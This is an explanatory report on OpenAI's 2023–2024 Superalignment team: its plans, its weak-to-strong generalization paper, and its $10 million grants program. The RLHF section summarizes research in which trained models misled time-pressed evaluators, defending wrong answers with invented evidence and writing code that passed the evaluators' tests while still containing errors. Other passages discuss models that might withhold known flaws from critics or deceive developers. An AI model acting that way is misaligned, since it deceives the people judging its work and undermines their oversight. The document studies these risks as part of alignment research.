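# What OpenAI's Superalignment Program Produced: Papers, Grants and Researchers, 2023–2026

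## The problem and the promises of July 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed a research team called Superalignment in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. The team's task was to find out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend, a problem also called superalignment. In December 2023 the team published its first paper, about a strong AI model learning from a weaker one. The same month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opened a $10 million grants program for outside researchers. The effort produced papers, funded projects and people who took up safety research, both while the team existed and afterwards through the grants.

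### Alignment and human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Nothing in that training rewards following instructions or telling the truth. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) counted both a user's instructions and their unstated expectations as intentions, such as the expectation that the model will not make things up or cause harm. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

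Their method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward answers that scored well. The reward model makes this last step practical because contractors could never read every answer.

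It worked well for the resources it took. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The fine-tuning took under 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

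RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but it is now only one part of a longer sequence of training stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. The newest stage rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. People don't have to judge those answers, but the original difficulty remains wherever no automatic check exists.

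### Where human judgment gives out

In August 2022, about a year before it announced the new team, OpenAI wrote that RLHF "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing", and that more capable models would take on work that people find much harder to evaluate. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's December 2023 call for grant applications, gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. A contractor would still have to approve or reject it, and the reward model would then learn whatever habits led to that decision. The training signal would be the same for a correct answer as for one that only looked correct to the contractor.

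A milder version of this failure is easy to produce. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Paid evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted the question-answering model's wrong answers 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. That model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests while still containing errors.

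Wen and colleagues took the correct answers to the reading questions from people who had no time limit, so their experiment tested judges who were short of time. Superalignment is concerned with judges who could not evaluate an answer however long they had, and no experiment with checkable answers can reproduce that directly. Still, the mechanism is the one OpenAI had predicted, and it appeared under ordinary training with no attempt to provoke it. The problem has since spread to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors.

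Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people, often with AI assistance, judge work too complex for them to check unaided. Jan Leike, then the head of alignment at OpenAI, explained the idea in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. In its simplest form, a second model reads the first model's code and writes a critique. People are bad at finding bugs but can usually confirm one that is pointed out to them. OpenAI had tried this on summaries in 2022 and found that written critiques raised the number of flaws people spotted by 50% on average. In a more ambitious form, recursive reward modeling, a person and an AI assistant together supervise the training of a stronger system, which can then help supervise an even stronger one.

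Filan objected to Leike that if the critic is also trained on human approval, it might learn to write critiques that merely sound good. Leike agreed that this was a real concern and proposed a way to measure it. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work and train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the sound one. They would then compare how often the copy detects the flaw with how often the model's written critique mentions it. A large gap would mean that the model has information about problems that it doesn't pass on to the human judge. Three years later, the method was still mostly confined to the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) acknowledges progress in limited settings but reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

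### What OpenAI announced

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced the new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It said that it had no solution for controlling such a system and that its current techniques would not scale. It gave itself four years to solve the "core technical challenges". In a footnote, it defined success as providing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

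Later that month, Leike gave Filan a more detailed schedule. He said the team should know which techniques it would use by mid-2025, have the main tool mostly finished by mid-2026, and solve the problem by mid-2027. He also said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. The team had about 20 people at the time, and Leike thought it unlikely to grow beyond a hundred.

People later disagreed about what OpenAI's pledge of computing power meant. OpenAI stated it twice on the same page. In the opening lines, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years" for the problem of aligning superintelligence. Neither version gives a number of chips or a timetable. The second also commits the compute to a problem that OpenAI expected many of its teams to work on, so it doesn't specify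 how much the Superalignment team itself would get.

The phrase "secured to date" has a fairly clear meaning. Leike told Filan that it covered all the compute OpenAI then had access to plus everything in its purchase orders. A fifth of that would be much less than a fifth of what the company would own by 2027, as Mowshowitz (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, though he still called the amount far beyond anyone's expectations. The schedule was much less clear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with the bulk at the end. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised share. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that put the figure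 at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Only the last of those three schedules is consistent with so small a share, and the team was disbanded before the fourth year.

### The automated alignment researcher

The team needed so much compute because it planned to align a superintelligence by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research itself, and running it at enormous scale. The idea was already the third pillar of OpenAI's approach in August 2022. Leike wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The difference matters because if people still do one task in a hundred, the same staff can support up to a hundred times as much research, and if they do one in a thousand, up to a thousand times. The first automated researcher would work on aligning its successor, which would do the same,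 and so on up to superintelligence.

Before handing work over to the automated researcher, the team had to align it. OpenAI divided that job into training, validation and stress testing. For training, it would use scalable oversight and study how models extend what they learn from tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot. For validation, it would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems in a model's internal workings. For stress testing, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

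The whole plan depends on a premise that Leike stated to Filan, that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. He also argued that the system could handle small, well-defined tasks and would need no long-run goals of its own. It could be less capable than a commercial product, he argued, because it would not have to compete in a market.

Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but doubted the plan. He argued that a machine able to do alignment research at a human level could also do research on making AI more capable, so the plan's first step would already produce a dangerous system. He also argued that small flaws in each system's alignment would pass to the next and accumulate. OpenAI had conceded part of this in 2022, when it listed among the plan's limitations that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous. Leike replied to the concern about capabilities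 that far more people already worked on them than on alignment, so equal help to both would benefit the smaller group more. That is a reasonable point about relative speed, but it doesn't address the accumulating flaws.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the sharpest recent criticism of Leike's premise. It points out that much alignment research consists of judgments that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon it. In alignment, people might discover a comparable error only after releasing a dangerous system. And when developers use human approval to train AI systems to do alignment research, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely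 to notice. Leike's premise therefore looks soundest where someone can rerun the code or check the proof. It is much weaker for judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe, which is the decision the rest of the research is meant to support.

### How to judge what it yielded

Bowkis and colleagues nonetheless call automating alignment research a leading proposal in 2026, so what OpenAI's attempt produced has some bearing on the debate over such plans. Because the field was so small, a defender can count the research and the recruits as a real gain even though the team did not solve its problem. A 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven researchers in a company of about 400, and blamed a shortage of good people working on the problem. OpenAI therefore used its announcement to court machine learning experts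 who had never worked on alignment, and its grants required no experience in it. Critics answer that the promise mainly reassured people while the company kept building stronger systems. Within weeks of the announcement, Shapira argued for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The defense depends on whether the gains last, because papers that nobody builds on and recruits who soon leave would not offset much.

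Durability depends on whether the money continued, whether the people stayed in the field, and whether the ideas stayed in use. Any of these can last without the others. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a fellowship that pays outside researchers to work on safety, although it had already dissolved Superalignment and two other safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Similarly, a former grant recipient may build a career in AI safety without ever returning to the project OpenAI paid for, and a method may lead to many academic papers while no company uses it on a product.

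Even good results on all of these would not show that the program caused them. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which a comparison of 2023 with 2026 does not measure. Some of the work was already under way. Leike wrote at the launch, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, and he told Filan that the new team was basically doing what the scalable alignment group had done before. DeepMind and Anthropic were pursuing related research. Some of the papers would probably have appeared under another team's name, and any researcher who came from another safety group was a loss to that group. A student who won a grant in 2024 and still works on safety in 2026 might have done so without the grant, since people who apply for safety grants have often already decided to go into the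 field. A fairer test would compare grant winners with equally strong applicants whom OpenAI turned down.

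## The first paper: a weak model teaching a strong one

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), on December 14, 2023, five months after announcing the team. Its twelve authors include the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The paper examines how well a strong AI model can learn a task when all of its labels come from a much weaker model, a question from the training part of the team's plan.

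Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision, whereas Burns and colleagues took poor supervision as given and studied how much a model could still learn from it. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum two months later, Burns and Izmailov (2024) described the two approaches as complementary, since either one might solve two-thirds of the problem and leave the rest to the other.

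### A small model in place of people

The team was worried about AI systems broadly smarter than people, but none existed in 2023, and nobody would have known how to measure the alignment of one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a preview talk given days before the paper came out, Burns (2023) divided earlier alignment researchers into two groups. Theorists could address future problems but had no experiments to correct their mistakes. Experimenters got quick feedback, but mostly on models that people could still supervise. To reproduce one central feature of the future problem, a supervisor less capable than the system it supervises, the team designed an experiment with a small model in place of people and a large model in place of a superhuman system.

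Burns told the audience that it was unclear what to expect. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, so the student might copy the teacher's mistakes too. But the student is a large pretrained model and already has abilities that the small teacher lacks. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has the information needed to judge whether that code does what the user asked. In that case the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the student should use, and even flawed labels might do that.

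For each task, the researchers compared three runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

1. **Teacher.** They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, then had it label a second set of examples that it had not seen.
2. **Student.** They fine-tuned a large model on the teacher's labels for that second set, errors and all.
3. **Ceiling.** They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score represents the best the large model can do on the task.

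They then scored all three models on test questions with known answers. From the scores they calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 0 if the student copies its teacher perfectly, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

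PGR can be used to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it doesn't show the size of the gap. In this example, a PGR of 50% leaves 15 points of accuracy unrecovered, and it would leave only 2 if the original gap were 4 points. Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which nobody would have for work that humans can't judge. Burns and colleagues repeatedly used true labels to check their methods during development, so they risked tuning the methods to the tests. To limit that risk, they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of development.

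The models were all base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning that they had gone through pretraining but not RLHF. They shared a general design and training data, but the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small member of this family with roughly GPT-2's ability. The actual GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not used.

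### Plain fine-tuning on three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the yes and no answers so that guessing would score 50%. A multiple-choice science question, for example, became several questions, each asking whether one candidate answer was right. The teacher labeled each question with a probability instead of a yes or no, so its labels also showed its confidence.

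Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. In an example from Burns and Izmailov's talk, a GPT-2-level teacher scored about 62% and GPT-4 trained on true labels scored about 90%. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of such a gap, which here would mean a score of about 76%. With the smallest teacher, however, the median PGR across the datasets was only about 25%. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging because the gap between people and AI systems should widen as the systems improve.

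Chess puzzles showed the opposite trend, with PGR falling as the student grew for any given teacher. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. Each puzzle, from the website Lichess, had one best move, which the model had to write out. The teacher learned from 50,000 puzzles, the student learned from the teacher's answers to another 50,000, and the researchers tested both on 5,000 more. The base models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Training on a much weaker teacher's answers sometimes made students worse at the puzzles than they had been before fine-tuning.

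The third task, training the reward model used in RLHF, was the closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT and measured how often each model picked the answer the human labeler had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. Burns told his December audience that the team arguably cared more about this setting.

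In the introduction to the December paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues concluded from these results that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. They changed this to "may scale poorly", the wording already in the December abstract, in a revised version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024). The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment measured the accuracy of reward models but did not train a language model against them. Its teachers were also small language models, whose mistakes may differ from those of people.

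### How much the student copied

Plain fine-tuning trains the student to match the teacher's labels, but the researchers did not want it to match them all. With unlimited data and training time, a student that minimized its training error would reproduce the teacher exactly, and PGR would be zero. The student can therefore outperform the teacher only if it fails to match some of the teacher's labels.

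Burns and colleagues saw this during training. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy against the true answers often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once, because it learned the task and then began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. But finding the peak requires true labels, so the researchers called this cheating and used it only to estimate what a better stopping rule could achieve.

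The researchers also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, the two often agreed at a higher rate than the teacher was right, so the student must have repeated some of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though a larger model should find it easier to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. Izmailov said that the team had not expected this and did not fully understand it.

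### Three ways to raise PGR

The most successful method encouraged the student to trust its own judgment when it disagreed with the teacher. Fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from their targets. Burns and colleagues added a second term to it, the auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, the whole loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

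Here *s* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, *w* is the teacher's, and *ŝ* is the student's prediction turned into a definite answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly a prediction fits its target. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, the second trains it to match its own current answer, and α sets their relative weight.

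The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blended target, (1 − α)·*w* + α·*ŝ*. Suppose the teacher puts the probability of yes at 0.3, the student puts it at 0.9, and α is 0.75. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 0.3. The confidence loss converts the student's 0.9 to 1, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps most of its confidence.

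Two details stop the student from reinforcing random guesses. Training starts with α at zero, so the student at first learns only from the teacher, and α rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The cutoff between yes and no also moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as yes, which matches the balanced datasets. Moving the cutoff is practical only when there are few possible answers. It made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few.

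On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost all of the performance gap. These results are the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher came close to the level of GPT-3.5. OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which placed the result somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and Izmailov said it hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets. When EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later repeated the experiment with much smaller open models, it found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helped at that scale.

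At the forum talk, a listener worried about aligning a system with a loss that rewards disagreement with its supervisor. Burns replied that in practice the supervisors would probably be people, and that the goal was to communicate the desired behavior to a model that already had the relevant knowledge. That answers part of the worry, but the confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already leans toward, so it helps when those leanings are closer than the labels to what the supervisor meant. They usually will be on questions about science. It is harder to know whether this holds for questions about the model's own conduct, and it could not be determined from these datasets.

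In the second method, bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest student. This resembles the team's planned chain of automated researchers. On the chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used two models between the first teacher and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had leveled off with plain fine-tuning.

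Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. The researchers explained that smaller steps help only if large steps are the problem. In chess, PGR fell as the gap between the models widened, but on the other tasks it stayed roughly level or rose. The chess result therefore gives the larger plan only limited support. It shows that a chain of models can preserve more skill than a single jump on chess puzzles, which each have one correct answer. It cannot show whether flaws in alignment would build up along the chain, as Mowshowitz feared.

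Neither method helped with reward modeling, so the team tried to make the task more familiar to the student first. Before training it on preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the comparison data, including both good and bad answers, without indicating which ones people had preferred. This step, called generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on true labels, so the researchers applied it to the ceiling model too and measured against that higher ceiling, which makes the gain more convincing. Stopping training at the ideal point as well brought PGR to about 30–40%, but finding that point requires true labels, so the combination could not be used in practice. The researchers also acknowledged that some conversations contained answers written by people or stronger models, from which the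 student might have learned something a weak supervisor could not provide.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Generative fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (22 datasets) | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Large gain for big gaps, up to nearly 80% | Small gain | No result |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero to above 40%, lower for bigger gaps | No result | Clear gain, mostly for larger students | No result |
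| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | No gain | No gain | Gain of about 10–20 points |

Many other ideas failed. Keeping only the labels that the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time, but not once its accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Several standard ways of preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely did not significantly improve results, nor did rephrasing the questions or adding random noise to the labels. The researchers had not tuned these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence against them.

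Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the right answers easier to find in the student's internal activity, even when the student's own answers remain flawed. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original base model and 78% after that model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues suggested that future work might use weak labels to bring out a concept in this way and then extract it with a simpler method, although their own probes still needed true labels.

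### Where the analogy breaks

Burns and colleagues named two important differences between their experiment and the real problem, and expected both to make their results look too good.

A future model may be much better at imitating its supervisors than the GPT-4 models were. Models that learn from human writing become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human judgments might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could produce a better one. The GPT-4 models had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models, and the larger ones were especially poor at it.

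The researchers tested how much the kind of error in the labels matters. Using one set of science questions, they built teachers from part of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the teachers' answers exactly. The students barely improved on these teachers. The researchers then made labels that were just as inaccurate but had random errors. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the students did far better than their labels. A teacher's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well its student will do.

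They also tried an extreme case on the language tasks, adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's answer. The student could now copy the teacher by reading the question. Average PGR dropped to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and to 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. This is a worst case, since no real supervisor would write their answer into the question, but it shows that the headline result depends on the teacher's errors being hard to copy. Human errors presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes, and the experiment gives no estimate of where. In response, the researchers proposed closer analogies, such as having third graders label data for the strongest available models.

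The other difference is that the pretraining data already contain human-level work on these tasks. Online forums contain many science questions with correct answers, so GPT-4 had probably been trained on examples close to the test material. The weak labels may only have drawn out what it had already learned from them. No person could have written such examples for a superhuman model's most important abilities, so those abilities might be harder to draw out.

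At Burns's preview talk, listeners asked whether prompting the model would work as well as fine-tuning it on weak labels. Burns agreed that prompting was competitive for the largest models, though clearly worse for smaller ones. In the paper, fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting with a few of the teacher's labeled examples. Burns and colleagues suspected that prompting benefits even more than fine-tuning from tasks already familiar to the model, which would make it a poorer guide to future systems.

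To address the problem of familiar data, they ran an experiment with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were two versions of DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels, so neither had been trained to predict the test categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%.

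This is a good reply to the narrow objection, since the students could not have been recalling labels from pretraining, but a broader one remains. The categories were ordinary objects that people can recognize and name, and a model that has seen enough pictures may well group them in much the same way. A model may have no equally natural way to represent whether a million lines of code are safe to run. The paper lists among its assumptions that the concepts that matter for alignment, such as honesty, will come naturally enough to a future model for weak supervision to bring them out.

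The paper lists other assumptions that are just as demanding. One is that the base model does not already have long-term goals of its own and is not deceiving its developers. Another is that the first systems able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, so that the gap between supervisor and student stays within the range the experiments covered. Burns and colleagues did not claim that these assumptions were true, and wrote that researchers should test them or find ways to do without them.

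The paper's methods produce a better student but include no way to verify that it is better, which remains a basic limitation. A member of Burns's audience pointed out that his charts relied on true answers, which would not exist for a superhuman system. Burns suggested checking whether the labels were consistent with several very different ways of generalizing. If they were, nobody should trust the one the model had happened to learn. He described this as mostly future work.

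The researchers wrote that if their findings never proved useful with existing models, that would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. Their example of a practical milestone was training GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision. Burns and Izmailov compared their hopes to the history of RLHF, which OpenAI's alignment team helped develop as a research idea in 2017 and which became essential to the company's products a few years later.

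### The released code

OpenAI released code with the paper under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change it. The main program repeats the three training runs on yes-or-no tasks with open models such as GPT-2 and Qwen, and includes the confidence loss. A separate program covers the image experiment. In its notes, OpenAI warned that the code was not well tested and that its settings differed from the paper's. It said the results were still qualitatively similar with a large gap between models and repeated runs.

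Outsiders could check the basic effect but not the paper's exact numbers, because OpenAI kept the ChatGPT comparison data private and, for confidentiality, replaced the names of the language datasets in the paper's charts with numbers in random order. Still, the design was easy to copy because it works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, and other researchers took it up quickly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used the same three runs and the same PGR formula almost two years later. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on the problem, with the 2023 method as one of their baselines.

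## The $10 million grants and the graduate fellowships

On December 14, 2023, the day the weak-to-strong paper came out, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program to pay outside researchers to work on the problem. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field".

### The terms

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. These grants ran for one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a funding notice from the University of Technology Sydney. Graduate students could apply for the one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, worth $150,000, with $75,000 as a stipend and $75,000 for computing power and research costs. Students who needed more computing power could apply for a grant instead.

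The program was open to people and institutions in most countries, subject to legal restrictions. OpenAI expected recipients to spend the money mainly on computing power, salaries, students and human data. Applicants could ask for more than $2 million, but OpenAI told them not to expect that much.

The announcement named weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability as the three main research directions. OpenAI hoped interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might lead to a lie detector for AI. Applicants could also propose work on other topics, such as honesty, tests of model behavior, resistance to hostile inputs, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The list covered much of the team's own plan, so the program mostly funded more work on OpenAI's existing agenda.

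Applicants did not need any experience in alignment. In his preview talk a few days earlier, Burns had told researchers that weak-to-strong experiments were easy to set up and needed little computing power, so universities could run them. He also said the experiments were closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment work that he knew of, and that outsiders could probably do much better than his team had. This was a sensible way to recruit machine learning researchers, but it attracted them to the part of the problem that has quick experiments and known answers. The main weakness of the weak-to-strong paper was how much those experiments differed from the real problem.

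The program was meant to be fast. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, about nine weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks, by March 17. It asked for short applications and advised people to describe their background, their concrete plans and why the work mattered for alignment. Applicants with preliminary approval still needed a final check and a grant agreement. In the program's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, OpenAI set a target of one month for completing these steps and transferring the money.

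The same document limited university overhead, meaning shared costs such as buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs, so a university could keep at most $20,000 of a $220,000 grant. For the fellowships, OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, not their universities, would decide how to use it.

### Who put up the money

OpenAI changed the program shortly before it opened. In his talk, Burns announced $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. That would account for most of the increase from $7 million to $10 million.

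The change from prizes to grants mattered for newcomers because a grant pays for work in advance, which suits a student or a lab without money for a new subject, while prize winners have to fund the work some other way first. Grants also require the funder to choose between proposals before there are any results. These grants covered the whole list of research directions, whereas the prizes would have rewarded work on one paper.

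OpenAI described the program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt but did not disclose how much he gave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a coauthor of the weak-to-strong paper who helped set up the grants, thanked Schmidt for his support on launch day. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, attributes "a portion" of the funding to him. The most specific claim is in a comment on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who fund and work on AI safety. It says that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was only publicizing and administering the program. The commenter gave no source.

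Tax records offer some support for that figure. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, reported $5,023,159 in contributions on its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, up from $1,611 in 2022. Contributions fell to $4,433 in 2024. A single gift of about $5 million, made in the year OpenAI announced the program, would explain the jump and would be half of the $10 million.

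The returns do not identify the donor, and one entry suggests that Schmidt did not give the money directly. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 includes a calculation of how much the nonprofit had depended on large donors over five years. There, OpenAI had to report any amount above 2% of its total support that came from a single donor other than a government or a publicly supported charity. It entered zero. A direct $5 million payment from Schmidt should have produced a large number. He may have given the money through a public charity that manages donors' funds, as wealthy donors often do, or the money may have come from someone else. The entry could also be a mistake. Half is still the best available estimate of Schmidt's share, but these documents do not confirm it.

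### Fifty awards from 2,700 applicants

TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile published by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, reports that OpenAI funded only 50 of 2,700 applicants. One recipient was the institute's own professor Zhiyuan Li, who shared an award with Sanjeev Arora of Princeton. The profile dates their award to April 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's deadline for responding to applicants, but OpenAI may have responded earlier and finalized the award in April.

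OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applications, or 1.9%. If it awarded the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000, the amount the University of Virginia received. The low success rate shows that demand for the money was high. It is weaker evidence of how many good proposals OpenAI rejected, because a short application takes little time to write and $100,000 or more is a strong incentive to send one.

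If OpenAI released its rankings, researchers could compare the later careers of the winners with those of the applicants who narrowly missed out. The program's stated aim was to bring new people into alignment, so OpenAI could also count how many applicants and how many winners were new to the field, since TTIC gives neither number.

The nonprofit's 2024 tax return is the closest thing to an official list of recipients. It lists 14 payments labeled "Superalignment Research Grant" to 13 US institutions, totaling $4,927,000.

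| Institution | Amount reported for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
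| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received almost 40% of this money. The median payment was $215,000, and none came near the advertised maximum of $2 million, although the larger ones could be first installments of longer grants. Almost all of the money went to universities, and EleutherAI is the only recipient on the list that is not a university or graduate institute.

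The list has no researchers' names or project titles, and its entries do not always match individual awards. Li and Arora won a grant together, for example, but their two institutions appear separately. Princeton's $420,000 may also include money for other projects.

### What recipients owed and what else they got

OpenAI asked recipients for a brief progress email every quarter and a write-up of their research, usually the resulting papers, at the end. It also expected them to make their results public. Some grants lasting several years might be paid in annual installments after a light review, and applicants had to include a budget for each year and a timetable of milestones.

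Universities would generally receive the money as a "gift", their term for funding with few contractual obligations. These terms left researchers free to change direction and spared newcomers much of the paperwork of a research contract. They also limited what OpenAI would learn. A quarterly email during the grant can show whether a project is on track, but not whether a student is still working on alignment two years later, and the published terms include no request for career updates after the grant ends.

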